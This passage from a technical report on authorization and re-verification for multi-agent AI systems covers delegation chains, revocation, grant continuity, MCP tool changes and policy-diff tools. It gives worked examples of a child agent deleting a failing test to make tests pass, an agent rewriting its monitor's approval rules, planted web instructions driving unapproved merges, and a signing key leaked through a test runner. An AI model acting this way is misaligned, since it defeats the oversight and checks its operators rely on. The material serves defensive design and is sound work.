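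*Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) closes this gap by tying each request to one authenticated path of delegation. An agent acting for Alice can use only the authority that came through Alice's path, and it can't switch paths to avoid a restriction. The system also doesn't combine permissions from separate paths. It needs trustworthy records of which path each request came from, and these would be hard to keep if an agent mixed Alice's and Bob's material in one context.

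Ibrahim and Li also let a delegation carry conditions other than a time limit, such as that the agent is inside the company's network. They describe a depth-bounded delegation too, which allows at most *K* onward hops, so *K* = 0 forbids passing the authority on at all. The policy then needs a separate relation for each number of hops up to *K*. Ibrahim and Li leave that expansion out of their core model, which therefore doesn't limit how long a chain may be.

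### How purpose gets lost

A permission specifies what an agent may do but usually not why. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind argue that delegation should also transfer responsibility and make the delegator's intent clear. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on human organizations, where it refers to the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without questioning them. If every agent in a chain has a wide zone, a small misunderstanding at the start can pass through all of them.

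Suppose a programmer asks the build agent to find out why the login test fails. The build agent tells a child agent to get the login tests passing, and the child deletes the failing test from the branch. Each grant of permissions was a subset of the one before, and permission to write to the branch includes permission to delete tests. The mistake happened when the build agent changed the task from explaining the failure to making the tests pass.

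Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognize such ambiguous requests and challenge them or ask a person. This would help with honest misunderstandings, but it depends on a language model's judgment, which a planted instruction can influence.

Muruaga's system instead records the task's purpose when the session starts, and no agent can change that record. It describes the goal and lists the resources and types of action that fit it, along with any resources that are off limits. Software can enforce these limits, but they only approximate the purpose. In the AgentDojo tests, 18 of 609 attacks succeeded, and in 14 of those the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user. If the user's task involves creating a calendar event, the system can't distinguish the user's event from the attacker's. It would probably also allow an agent to delete the login test, since changing files on the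 branch is a normal part of fixing a bug.

### When revocation takes effect

Revocation is the withdrawal of authority before it expires. Gallo lists three ways to handle it in a delegation chain, without choosing one: block only new hops, invalidate authority already passed on, or cancel the whole chain. In AgentKernel, revoking an agent's card also invalidates the cards of all its descendants. In Ibrahim and Li's system, removing one delegation from the central records has a similar effect, because the engine refuses the next request from any agent that no longer has a valid chain, though an agent with a second valid chain keeps its access.

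Canceling every delegation below an agent can be excessive when only some of the work is at risk. Khan and Syed therefore separate the authority an agent has received from the part it can use now. In their example, a user delegates through agents A and B to agent C, which may read and write a resource. When a monitor reports a security problem at A, the system refuses C's next attempt to write, because the example's policy makes writing depend on A's condition. Reading does not depend on it, so C can still read, and its credentials remain valid.

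Restrictions can also pass up the delegation chain. If C reads hostile text, the system can restrict all work that depends on C's branch, including B's part in it, without affecting B's other tasks. If a required report about an agent's condition is missing or too old, the system refuses the action.

Khan and Syed state five properties of this design. One is that an agent can never use more authority than it received, because the system only removes actions from the set the agent was given. They report no measurements. The design depends on another system to detect the problem and can't stop an action that is already running.

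How quickly a revocation takes effect depends mainly on where the token is checked. Suppose the build agent receives a one-hour token at 10:00 and the company revokes it at 10:05. A service that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept the token until 11:00. A central check can refuse the next call if it has received the revocation. Shorter-lived tokens reduce the delay, but agents must renew them more often.

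To represent this delay, a formal model should treat the company's decision to revoke authority and the moment the decision takes effect as separate transitions. Between the two, the agent can still take any action its old authority allowed. If the model combines them into one step, a checker could confirm that a revoked agent never merges code, even though the running system lets it merge for another 55 minutes.

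## Which changes make an earlier approval or proof out of date?

An approval can become out of date because the agent changes, even if no one decides to revoke it. Zhang and Zhang describe a user who authorizes a coding agent to find out why a test fails. The agent might then save untrusted tool output as a rule for future work, replace a local test routine with one that uses the network, or hand the next stage to a subagent that publishes releases. If the grant stays in force, the changed agent has all the authority the user gave the earlier version.

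The question of when an existing grant survives a change in the agent or its setting is called authorization continuity. The authority a task needs can also change. It rises if the only available test runner starts reporting to a remote service, because every way of finishing the task now sends data over the network. It falls if a local check replaces a networked one. It can also change without rising or falling, as when the old plan read a local password and the new plan calls a remote service instead.

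If permissions simply follow what an agent needs, they depend on the agent's plan. An attacker who has altered the agent's memory or tools can alter the plan too, and the system would then grant whatever the attacker wanted.

### Six classes of change

Zhang and Zhang sort changes into six classes based on why each might make a grant out of date. The table applies their classes and suggested responses to the software company's agents.

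| Class | Example | Assumption it upsets | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control state | The build agent switches from a model on the company's machines to one that an outside provider runs | What the build agent reads stays inside the network | Examine the agent again, and continue only if the grant allows this kind of change |
| Capability | A new version of the test runner sends results to an outside service | Test machines can't send data out | Recalculate the possible effects, then reduce authority or request a new grant |
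| Delegation | The build agent starts a release subagent that can read the signing key | All subagents are test subagents | Limit the child to its own subtask |
| Task phase | Merged code starts going straight to customers | Someone can undo a bad merge before it does harm | Require a separate check before the new phase |
| Trust context | The build agent saves a sentence from a web page as a standing rule | Standing rules come from the company | Track where saved text came from, and review it before high-impact actions |
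| Enforcement | The monitor starts reading its approval rules from the branch | The build agent can't change the monitor | Block the action, and allow such changes only from outside the agent's control |

Several of these changes invalidate the company's formal check. The check of P2 assumed that the build agent could read the signing key without sending it anywhere. Once an outside provider runs the model, everything in the agent's context, including the key, goes to that provider. The new test runner also opens a route out of the network. The enforcement change breaks P1 because the build agent can write a rule that exempts its own merges from approval. The release subagent doesn't violate P3 if its parent has all the same permissions, but the search of 16 states didn't include the subagent.

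A change can invalidate a person's approval without affecting the proof. Suppose the company replaces the build agent's model with another that also runs on the company's own machines. The proof still holds because it covers any action the model might choose. But if a manager approved the agent because the old model had worked well for months, that reason no longer applies. Similarly, if merged code starts going straight to customers, P1 still guarantees that a person approves any merge that web text could have influenced, but the people giving those approvals may have been reading the code less carefully than they now need to.

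The classes overlap. For example, a sentence saved from a web page belongs to trust context, but it also changes the control state because it will influence later actions. Zhang and Zhang therefore offer the classes as a checklist of what to re-examine. They don't think every change should end a grant. A web page used for only one answer, for instance, may not matter to it.

### Why a grant can lapse while its effects stay within bounds

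In this model, a grant fixes three things when the user issues it. The effect ceiling *B* is the set of protected effects the grant can ever allow. The initial authority *P*₀ is a subset of *B*. The transition envelope lists the kinds of change the grant may survive.

While the agent works, the system can propose a different level of authority. At time *t*, the monitor limits the proposal to the ceiling:

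`Pₜ = Pₜ(proposed) ∩ B`

Authority may be reduced at any time. Any other change must meet the grant's conditions for evidence, which might include a record of passing tests. The monitor also compares every change since the grant began with the transition envelope. If any falls outside it, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action.

| | Proposed authority within the ceiling | Proposed authority above the ceiling |
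|---|---|---|
| **All changes inside the envelope** | The grant continues | The grant continues, but the monitor removes the excess authority |
| **Any change outside the envelope** | The monitor suspends the grant | The monitor suspends the grant |

Suppose the company's envelope allows new memories and minor tool updates but not a change of model provider. If the company switches providers, the monitor suspends the grant even if the build agent requests the same effects as before. Evidence of good performance can't restore the grant, so a person has to intervene.

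Even if the company accepts every effect under the ceiling, it can still matter which agent causes them, because a ceiling can't express everything the company cares about. A ceiling that permits merging permits both good and bad merges, and the company may have included merging only because it trusted a particular agent. Zhang and Zhang's proof that changes can't push effects above the ceiling doesn't cover whether that trust is still justified after a change.

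The limits on which changes an approval covers probably matter less when an agent's permissions allow little harm. An agent that can only run tests on a disposable copy of public code could change in almost any way without much risk, but one that can merge code or move money needs a shorter list of changes allowed without a new review.

The envelope itself can't change during the grant. If it shrank whenever the agent gave up some authority, a tool update allowed on Monday might count as a violation on Tuesday, and the agent would lose its grant for voluntarily reducing its permissions.

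A list of allowed changes can also fail because changes that are harmless alone may be unsafe together. For example, adding a software library and editing a configuration file could together open a route to the network. Zhang and Zhang call this compositional drift and consider it the main open problem in their model. Until it is solved, they want the monitor to re-estimate the agent's effective authority before each protected action. The estimate must err on the high side, because nobody can calculate exactly what an agent could do with shell commands and outside services.

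### Why matching tool lists are not enough

A simpler rule would end the grant whenever the agent's list of tools changes and keep it otherwise. This rule would end some grants that are still valid and keep some that are out of date.

An agent's list of permitted tools can stay the same even after a change that should end its permission to use them. For example, the company's test runner is still listed as "run tests" after it starts sending results to an outside service. The list also stays the same when the agent saves a hostile instruction or when someone weakens the approval rules.

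The clearest example is a change of task phase. Zhang and Zhang describe an agent that stays the same but moves from testing code on its own machine to pushing a branch to a remote repository. It can't complete the new step without changing that repository, so it needs authority that testing didn't require.

The list can also change when the grant should remain valid. If a developer renames "run tests" to "test", or updates a tool whose effects the monitor already restricts, the agent can do nothing new. Matching lists are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a grant to remain valid. A difference is still worth investigating because it is easy to detect and may mean the agent has a new capability.

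### What an approval can cover

A system can tie an approval to several things, including the tool list and a hash, which is a short fingerprint calculated from data. If anything in the data changes, the hash changes too.

| What the approval covers | Changes it can miss | Needless interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| A whole session | Every change until the session ends | None |
| A name | Anything that changes behind the name | Only after a harmless renaming |
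| A tool list | New task phases, saved instructions, weaker enforcement | After harmless tool updates |
| An exact hash of the agent's state | Anything outside the hashed data, such as code on a remote server | After every harmless edit |
| Listed classes of change | Changes that the monitor can't see or puts in the wrong class | Depends on the list |
| A single action | Changes that the person doesn't notice when approving | At almost every step |

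Suppose the build agent's memory, tools and settings change 200 times a month, and two of those changes are dangerous. With an exact hash, a person has to review all 200 changes to catch the two dangerous ones, which risks the consent fatigue that NIST warns about. A list of classes that exempts memory updates from review might reduce the requests to 20, but it would miss a dangerous memory update.

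Exact hashes seem suitable for approval rules and for the commands that start tools, because these rarely change and a bad edit can do great harm. Memory changes too often for exact hashes, so a monitor could let the agent save memories freely but require a new approval before a memory from an untrusted source influences a merge.

Nobody can yet say from Zhang and Zhang's work how often these choices matter in practice, because they don't measure any deployed system. They suggest replaying the same tasks with controlled changes and recording four results:

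- how often an old grant stays in force
- how often the changed agent causes effects outside the original set
- how often a harmless change suspends the grant
- how often users have to authorize the agent again

### Cursor's approval by name

A flaw in the AI code editor Cursor shows what can happen when an approval covers only a name. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) describe in *CVE-2025-54136* how their team at the security company Check Point found it. Cursor read its MCP settings from a file inside each project. Each entry in the file had a name, a command to run on the user's computer, and optional arguments. Cursor asked the user to approve an entry the first time it appeared.

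Cursor tied the approval to the entry's name. If someone later changed the command or its arguments, Cursor ran the new version without asking again. Programmers often share project files, so anyone with permission to edit a shared project could make a colleague's computer run a command the colleague had never seen. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) reports a severity score of 7.2 out of 10 for the flaw.

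Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July without mentioning it in the release notes. Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that the user now has to accept or reject any change to an MCP configuration, even an added space, before it takes effect.

Asking for approval again after someone adds a space is unnecessary, but the inconvenience seems worth it for a file that can start programs. The fix still leaves one of the gaps in the table above, because the configuration contains the command that starts a tool but not the tool's code. If the command starts a program that someone later updates, or connects to a remote server, the tool's behavior can change while the configuration stays the same.

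### Zhou's capability binding

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes tying an agent's credentials to the code of its tools as well as their names. Each agent gets a signed certificate that identifies its model and the model's provider and version. The certificate also contains a hash of the agent's tools, calculated with the standard function SHA-256:

`H = SHA-256(list of (tool ID, version, code hash, permissions))`

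When the agent requests access to a protected credential, a verifier recalculates the hash *H* from the agent's current tools. If it differs from the hash in the certificate, the verifier refuses the request. The verifier also checks the certificate's signatures, the limits on the agent's trust level, and whether anyone has revoked the certificate. If the agent gains a tool or a tool's code changes, the agent loses access until a person or organization authorizes it again.

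Zhou leaves memory and conversation out of the hash, reasoning that tools determine which actions are possible and rarely change, whereas context determines which actions the agent chooses and changes in every interaction. This avoids constant interruptions, but the certificate stays valid even when the agent saves a hostile instruction or moves from testing to deployment. Zhou's system also keeps a tamper-evident log, which can help investigators trace a hostile instruction after it has done damage.

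Closed-source tools expose a more serious weakness. The verifier can't read their code, so the hash covers only a public description with the tool's name, version and interface. If an outside vendor runs the company's test runner, the vendor could start sending results elsewhere without changing the description, and the certificate would still match.

The computing cost is small. On an Apple M2 computer, Zhou measured these times:

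| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| Hashing 100 tools | 0.052 milliseconds |
| Verifying a certificate chain | 0.097 milliseconds |
| All checks and logging for one MCP call | about 0.62 milliseconds |
| A typical MCP call without the checks | 50–500 milliseconds |

In a test with five agents and real calls to Anthropic's Claude models, the whole system added about 10 milliseconds to a run of about 60 seconds, or less than 0.02%. A more private version lets an agent prove facts about its certificate without revealing all its tools, and verifying the proof takes 13.8 milliseconds. People probably spend more time than this reauthorizing agents after harmless tool updates, which these figures don't include.

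The system detected all seven attacks that Zhou ran against the five agents, including an added tool and a tool with altered code. It raised no false alarms in 90 runs without attacks, but interruptions could still be common because the system is designed to stop an agent after any tool update, even a harmless one.

A provider might also change a model without changing its name or version. To detect this, Zhou suggests rerunning recorded prompts and comparing the new answers with the old ones. If 50 randomly chosen prompts all pass, one can be 99% confident that no more than about 9% of similar prompts would fail. An attacker could still confine harmful behavior to that 9%. In Zhou's tests on small models with hidden malicious behavior, the method detected about 99% of the replacements, because adding that behavior had also changed the models' ordinary answers.

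The comparison is harder for models that give different answers each time. On a scale where 1 means identical text, repeated answers averaged 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. A low score for a model like Kimi K2.5 may reflect normal variation, so it is weak evidence that the provider has changed anything.

### How an MCP client learns about a change

A permission can't expire when it should if the monitor isn't notified of the change. In one of Zhang and Zhang's constructions, the harness loads a new network tool without notifying the monitor. When the agent then asks to run a test, the monitor applies its rules correctly to outdated information and allows the request, and the harness sends the test's output to an outside server. The agent can repeat this any number of times. Zhang and Zhang argue that researchers should first measure whether the monitors in real products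 detect changes at all.

MCP servers may change their tools while agents are using them. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, recommends but doesn't require that a server that supports change notices send one when its list of tools changes. The client has to request these notices, because Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) forbids servers to send any kind of notice that the client hasn't requested. If a connection to a server on the same computer breaks and restarts, the client must subscribe again, because the server doesn't remember earlier subscriptions.

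The notice contains no details of the change, so the client is expected to discard its stored list, fetch the new one, and work out the differences itself. Without a notice, it may keep using the stored list until a time limit expires. In an example from Model Context Protocol (2026), that limit is five minutes.

*Tools* doesn't require the client to ask the user to approve a tool again when it changes. It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that applications show which tools the model can use. It requires clients to distrust a server's annotations about how a tool behaves, unless they trust the server.

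Change notices help keep a tool list current but are a weak security measure. The server sends them, so a compromised server can withhold them. They also cover only changes to the list, so a server can replace the code behind an existing tool without having to send one.

Some clients may also ignore the notices. In *MCP*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user reports that neither Cursor nor Claude Code acted on a notice during a session, and that the new tool remained unavailable until the session restarted. This is one user's account, and ignoring the notice didn't give the agent any new authority. The risk is greater when a server changes an existing tool, because the agent can keep calling it under the old approval.

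A safer client would save the description and input format of each tool the user approved, compare them with every new list, and ask for approval again if they differ. This would catch many visible changes without relying on notices, but it wouldn't detect new code on the server. A formal model should therefore assume that a tool's behavior can change at any time and that the client may detect the change late or never. If P2 still holds under that assumption, for example because the network blocks every outside connection from the tool, the proof doesn't depend on the server reporting its own changes.

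## What must be checked again after a change, and what still stands?

Most proofs depend on how some tools behave, so when a tool changes, the company has to work out which results it can keep. It is better to start by asking whether the change lets the system do anything new than to repeat every check after every change. Repeating every check would be slow, and it would be useless if nobody had first updated the model of the system, because the checker would search the old model and pass it again.

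### Adding and removing steps

Suppose a change removes some of a model's transitions, adds none, and keeps the same states and starting state. Every sequence of transitions in the new model was also possible in the old one, so if none broke P1 before, none does now. The same reasoning applies to any safety property. Adding a transition can break a safety property, because the new transition may complete a sequence that violates it.

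Liveness properties are easier to break, because removing a step can leave the system stuck before the required event happens, and adding one can create a loop that postpones the event forever. Reachability properties, which state that something is possible, still hold when steps are added but may fail when steps are removed.

| Kind of property | After removing steps | After adding steps |
|---|---|---|
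| Safety, such as P1 and P2 | Still holds | Check again |
| Liveness, such as "every test run eventually finishes" | Check again | Check again |
| Reachability, such as "a merge is possible" | Check again | Still holds |

It is easy to misapply this rule by assuming that taking away a permission always takes away a step. Suppose the company's monitor skips human approval for agents that have no permission to receive web text:

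`allow merge if approved ∨ ¬may_receive_web_text`

The build agent has that permission, so it needs approval. The company then withdraws the permission as a precaution, and a new run becomes possible:

1. The build agent receives a web page with planted instructions.
2. The company withdraws the build agent's permission to receive web text.
3. The build agent merges code without approval.

Before the withdrawal, the monitor would have refused the third step. The rule depends on the absence of a permission, so removing the permission allowed that step and broke P1. A safer rule would use the fact *web*, which stays true once web text has arrived.

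P3 has a similar weakness. If the company takes "run tests" away from the build agent but leaves its test subagent running, the subagent has a permission that its parent lacks. Removing the permission breaks P3 because it puts the agents in a state that the old model could not reach.

Adding a condition to a written policy can also make it allow more, if the condition narrows an exception. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives the example of an agent that may apply bulk discounts to orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes a limited-edition product. If someone narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items, an order for 73 limited-edition items gets a discount that the old policy did not allow.

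### The new test runner

Suppose the company replaces its test runner with one that uploads logs to an outside service. The tool is still called "run tests", and the access matrix stays the same. But the model now needs a new step for the upload, and P2 (the signing key never leaves the company network) must be checked again.

The following run violates P2:

1. The build agent reads the signing key, which makes *key* true.
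2. The build agent starts the test subagent and includes the key in its instructions, which makes *child* true.
3. The subagent runs a test with the key in its input. The runner copies the input into its log and uploads the log, which makes *leaked* true.

The subagent is not allowed to read the key from storage, but its parent can still send it text that contains the key. No agent exceeds its permissions when this happens.

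To find this run, the checker needs a model that includes the upload and a definition of *leaked* that covers the key reaching any outside service. In the original model, *leaked* became true only if the key reached the web agent, which was the only route out of the network. If the company adds the upload but keeps that definition, the checker will still pass P2.

With both corrections, the violation is possible from any of the eight states in which *key* is true. It doesn't require the subagent, because the build agent can run tests itself. A checker that tries the shortest runs first would report a two-step violation in which the build agent reads the key and then runs a test containing it. Keeping the key out of the subagent's instructions would therefore not fix the problem.

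Blocking outside connections from the test machines would fix it by removing the new step. The company would then have to check that tests still finish, because the runner might wait forever for the log service to reply. The company could instead move the key into a separate signing service, so that the build agent can request a signature but never read the key. *Key* then stays false, only eight of the original 16 states remain, and the runner can't upload a key that no agent has. The upload could still send the company's source code outside, which none of the three properties forbids.

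P3 still holds. Both the build agent and the subagent may run tests, so both gain the ability to upload logs, and the subagent still can't do anything its parent can't. P3 would no longer hold if the company gave only the subagent a login for the log service.

P1 (no merge caused by web text without human approval) needs more information about the runner. The company can keep the old result if the runner has no way to change the repository, because an upload has no effect on approvals or merges. Otherwise, it has to find out:

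- whether the runner has its own login to the repository, which might let it merge code without going through the monitor
- whether the runner writes files to the branch, and whether the monitor then cancels any earlier approval
- whether the log service can send text back to an agent

The last point matters only if the monitor waives approval for runs that have received no web text. A reply from the log service is also outside text, but it doesn't come through the web agent, so *web* would stay false and the monitor would wrongly waive approval.

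### Comparing two versions of a policy

Change-impact analysis finds the behaviors and proved properties that a change can affect. For a written access policy, the most direct method is to find every request that the old and new versions answer differently. Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues (2005), in *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies*, describe a tool called Margrave that does this in four steps:

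1. It turns each attribute in the policy, such as "role is student" or "action is assign", into a yes-or-no variable.
2. It converts each version of the policy into a decision diagram. A path through the diagram tests the variables in a fixed order and ends in a result, such as permit, deny or "not applicable".
3. It follows both diagrams at once and labels each combined ending with the old and new results.
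4. It lists the requests whose result changed. The user can narrow the list, for instance to requests that the new version permits and the old one did not.

The diagrams make this practical because they share identical parts and leave out variables that don't affect the result. They can grow exponentially in the worst case, but Fisler and colleagues say the diagrams usually stay much smaller.

In the main example in the Margrave paper, a university adds teaching assistants to its grading policy and carelessly gives them the same rights as professors. Margrave finds eight kinds of request that the new policy permits and the old one did not. Four involve final grades, which adding assistants should not have affected. A careful administrator could notice the mistake without having written any formal property, which helps because few organizations have a complete list of properties. An administrator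 who sees "source code may go to the log service" in a list of changes might object even if no rule forbids it.

Fisler and colleagues also tested Margrave on the policy of a working system for managing academic conferences. The policy had 50 variables, which allow about 1.1 × 10^15 combinations. Reading and converting the policy took 2,050 milliseconds on a 1.5 GHz computer, but comparing two converted versions took 2 milliseconds. A later version of Margrave, described in Racket's *The Margrave Tool for Policy Analysis*, can return a single concrete example of a difference. In one example, someone who is both an author and a reviewer asks to read an assigned paper despite a conflict of interest.

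Margrave's results depend on the assumptions its user supplies. The university example assumes that no professor is also a student. If one person has both roles, the comparison leaves out every request that person could make.

### Zelkova and the check for new access

AWS uses a constraint solver to make similar comparisons on a much larger scale. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues describe Zelkova in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*. Zelkova translates each policy into a formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows, which are those covered by at least one "allow" statement and no "deny" statement.

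To find out whether a new policy allows anything more than an old one, a solver looks for a request that satisfies this formula:

`new ∧ ¬old`

The new policy is no more permissive than the old one if the old one also allows every request that the new one allows. Suppose the company has a network policy that lets test machines connect only to internal addresses, and someone adds the log service to the allowed destinations. The solver would find that the new policy allows a connection to the log service and the old one doesn't. It would find nothing if the company compared only the agents' permissions, because "run tests" appears in both versions. A comparison can detect the new runner only if some policy specifies where the runner may send data.

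Backes and colleagues also compare policies with fixed upper and lower bounds. For an agent, the upper bound could be the effect ceiling, and the lower bound could list the permissions the agent needs. Removing a permission can't allow new forbidden requests, but it may leave the agent unable to finish its work, and a check against the lower bound would show this. A fixed upper bound also catches a series of small, separately approved additions that together exceed what the company meant to allow.

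The AWS Config service reruns Zelkova whenever someone creates a resource or changes its policy. Developers can also ask for an edited policy to be compared with a reference policy. AWS's *Checks for validating policies* describes a check that fails if the edited policy grants access that the reference doesn't, and the reference can be the version already in use. In an example from AWS, this check runs automatically each time a programmer proposes a change to a policy.

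If the service can't determine whether a policy grants new access, the check fails. This can block a harmless edit, but it makes a pass strong evidence that the edit grants no new access. The check uses only the text of the policies, so it won't detect, for example, a change in whether an account belongs to a particular organization.

### Cedar and its use for agents

Cedar is an open-source policy language that AWS designed to be easier to analyze. Programmers write Cedar policies alongside a schema, which lists the kinds of users, actions and resources. *Cedar* (2024) shows how changing the schema can invalidate a proof about the policies, even if their text stays the same.

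In the example, two policies let certain people write to a repository and sort its incoming reports. A programmer replaces them with one policy that covers both actions, and the solver proves that the two versions allow the same requests. Someone later adds a new action to the schema as a subtype of writing. The combined policy allows the new action because it covers subtypes, but the original pair doesn't because it named each action exactly. The two versions are no longer equivalent, so the company has to repeat the proof even though nobody edited a policy.

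AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a free tool that compares two sets of policies for each combination of user type, action and resource type. It gives one of four results, which fit the rule about adding and removing steps:

| Result for the new policies | What the company should check |
|---|---|
| Equivalent | Nothing, if the schema and the facts about users and resources are the same |
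| Less permissive | Liveness, and whether agents can still do their work |
| More permissive | Safety properties that the added requests could affect, and liveness |
| Incomparable: each version allows something the other doesn't | Safety and liveness |

The condition in the first row matters because Cedar policies can refer to facts stored elsewhere. If the rule that waived approval for agents without web permission were a Cedar policy, and the permission were stored as a fact about the build agent, withdrawing the permission would let the build agent merge without approval. The policy itself wouldn't change, so the tool would still report "equivalent".

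*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, 2026) describes a gateway that checks each of an agent's tool calls against Cedar policies before allowing it. AWS says the system builds the schema from the tools' MCP descriptions and analyzes the whole set of policies when someone attaches them to a gateway. If it finds a logical error, such as a rule that another rule cancels completely, it rejects them and explains the problem. The schema helps when a tool's name or inputs change, but the company's new test runner could have exactly the same description as the old one, and then the schema would not show the change.

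The published running times suggest that a company could compare its policies after every edit:

| Tool | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Margrave | Compare two converted versions of a policy with 50 variables | 2 milliseconds |
| Zelkova | Answer one million randomly chosen questions about real policies | 99% within 160 milliseconds each |
| Cedar | Compare the old and new policies of three sample applications | Medians of about 45 to 134 milliseconds |

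The tests used different computers and tasks, so these figures don't show which tool is fastest. Describing what a new tool does will probably take people much longer than any of these comparisons.

### Reusing the states already searched

A policy comparison covers one request at a time, but P1 and P2 concern sequences of steps, so a change that affects them may require another model check. Incremental model checking reduces the computation by reusing the previous search. *A Syntactic-Semantic Approach to Incremental Verification* (2013) describes the aim as isolating the states that a change affects and reusing as many of the others as possible.

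*Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties* (2026) describes two versions of this idea. Incremental state-space exploration saves the old state graph and, during the next search, identifies which transitions must be run again. Regression model checking first labels as "dangerous" the parts of the graph that the change could affect, then leaves the rest out of the search.

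For the new test runner, the first method would work as follows:

1. The checker loads the 16 states and the transitions between them from the last successful check.
2. It marks every transition in which an agent runs a test. The build agent can do this in all 16 states and the subagent in the eight where it exists, so there are 24 such transitions.
3. It recalculates those 24 transitions with the upload included and keeps the others.
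4. It explores any new states and tests the properties there.

Twelve of the 24 transitions now lead to a leak, eight through the build agent and four through the subagent. The checker could stop after finding the first of these. A full search would be just as quick in a model this small, but avoiding one could save a lot of time when a model has millions of states and a change affects only a few of them.

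This method is only as reliable as the marking in the second step. Suppose the new runner also writes files to the branch, but the person who updates the model knows only about the uploads. The checker will reuse the old results for merges and could miss a violation of P1. If the company doesn't know what a new tool can do, it should mark everything the tool could reach. When a change affects something that every transition uses, such as the monitor, few of the old results can be reused.

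### Component contracts

A company can also limit a re-check by dividing the system into components and writing a contract for each. A contract lists what the component may assume about the rest of the system and what it guarantees. The company proves properties of the whole system from the guarantees alone. If a replacement component keeps the same guarantees under the same assumptions, those proofs still stand, and the company needs to check only the replacement.

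The test runner's contract might assume that it receives repository files and arbitrary text from an agent. It could then offer these guarantees:

| Guarantee | Property that depends on it | New runner |
|---|---|---|
| Sends nothing outside the company network | P2 | Broken |
| Changes nothing in the repository | P1 | Unknown until the company investigates |
| Gives no agent a new permission | P3 | Kept |

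The company has to check P2 again because one guarantee is broken, and it has to investigate the runner before keeping P1 because it doesn't know whether the other guarantee still holds. A new component may also need stronger assumptions than the old one. If the new runner works only with an internet connection, it doesn't fit the contract, even if it would otherwise keep every guarantee.

The 2017 review *Handling state space explosion in verification of component-based systems* describes INVEST, a method for verifying systems whose components change while they run. INVEST checks components separately where possible and uses an incremental strategy after someone adds, removes or modifies one. This is close to what an agent system needs, because tools and subagents are added and removed during a task.

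Contracts are most useful when something other than the component enforces them. If P2 relies on a vendor's promise that its runner sends nothing outside, the company has to examine every new version of the runner. If a firewall blocks all outside connections from the test machines, the runner's code can change without affecting P2, but the company has to check the firewall again whenever someone changes its rules.

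### Which checks to repeat

The table shows how these methods apply to common changes at the software company, assuming the existing model is accurate and only one thing changes at a time.

| Change | Assumptions it affects | Checks to repeat | What can stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tool for the build agent | The list of possible steps and their effects | P1 and P2 with the new steps; whether the agent's permissions are dangerous together | P3, if no child receives the tool |
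| New interface, such as queries from the build agent to the web agent | Where data and requests can travel | P2 for outgoing data; P1 for incoming text | P3, if no permissions change |
| Wider scope, such as letting the test subagent write to the branch | Which requests the policy allows | Policy comparison; P3; P1 and P2 for the added requests | Safety results that don't involve the added requests |
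| New subagent role | Which agents may create which others, and with what permissions | P3; limits on depth and number; P1 and P2 with the new role | Comparisons between existing parents and children |
| New model version on the same machines | How well and how safely the model usually behaves | Tests of performance and of resistance to planted instructions; any liveness result that assumed good behavior | P1, P2 and P3, if the proofs let the model choose any action |
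| Changed monitor | Which actions the system refuses, and whether it checks them all | Every property the monitor enforces | Only results that don't rely on the monitor |

A new model version on the same machines needs no new safety proof, as explained earlier. If the new version runs on an outside provider's machines, the company should also treat it as a new interface.

If someone edits only the monitor's rules, comparing the new rules with the old ones may show that they allow nothing more. A change to the monitor's code needs a wider check, even if it looks small, because a bug could let through actions that the rules forbid.

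### A procedure for handling changes

A company can combine these methods into a routine with five steps.

1. **Record the assumptions behind each result.** The record for P2 would include the versions of the model, policies, schema and monitor, along with the assumption that test machines can't send data outside. It should also give the definition of *leaked*, since an outdated definition can hide a violation.
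2. **Detect the change.** The company compares the running system with that record and looks for behavior that contradicts it, such as a test machine trying to reach an outside address.
3. **Suspend or narrow the agent's authority.** The monitor blocks every action that relies on a result now in doubt.
4. **Check again.** The company updates the model, then uses the cheapest method that covers the change. It treats an "unknown" result or a timeout as a failure.
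5. **Restore authority.** If the checks pass, the company issues a new grant for the changed system and saves a new record.

The second step is probably the hardest to do reliably. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* warns that companies often review agents' permissions only as often as their staff's, perhaps once a year, although agents' permissions can drift much faster as developers add tools and prompts. It recommends near-real-time alerts when someone edits a policy, but these wouldn't detect the new test runner because no policy changed. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) suggests comparing several sources, such as code, deployments and credentials, and investigating any disagreement. A running program that has a login but appears nowhere in the company's code deserves immediate attention.

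The third step needs care because narrowing the wrong permission may not stop the leak. If the company stops the build agent from reading the key, any agent that has already read it can still put it in a test, and an earlier run may have left the key on the branch. Cutting the test machines' outside connections stops the leak in both cases. Oswal and Cadeddu's system checks a kill switch before every authorization, so a suspension takes effect at the agent's next action but would not stop an upload that has already started.

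Individual approvals can also become outdated during these steps. Suppose a person approves a merge on Monday because the tests passed, and the company discovers on Tuesday that the runner is faulty. The build agent may still have permission to merge, but the reason for approving this merge no longer holds. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) proposes comparing the approval record with the current facts immediately before the action. If the record includes the runner's version, the system can stop Monday's merge and ask for another review.

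A successful re-check covers only what happens from then on. The new runner may have been running for a week before anyone noticed the uploads, and P2 had no valid proof during that week. Before restoring the agents' authority, the company should search the uploaded logs for the signing key. If it can't rule out a leak, it should replace the key.

### Whether checking every action is enough

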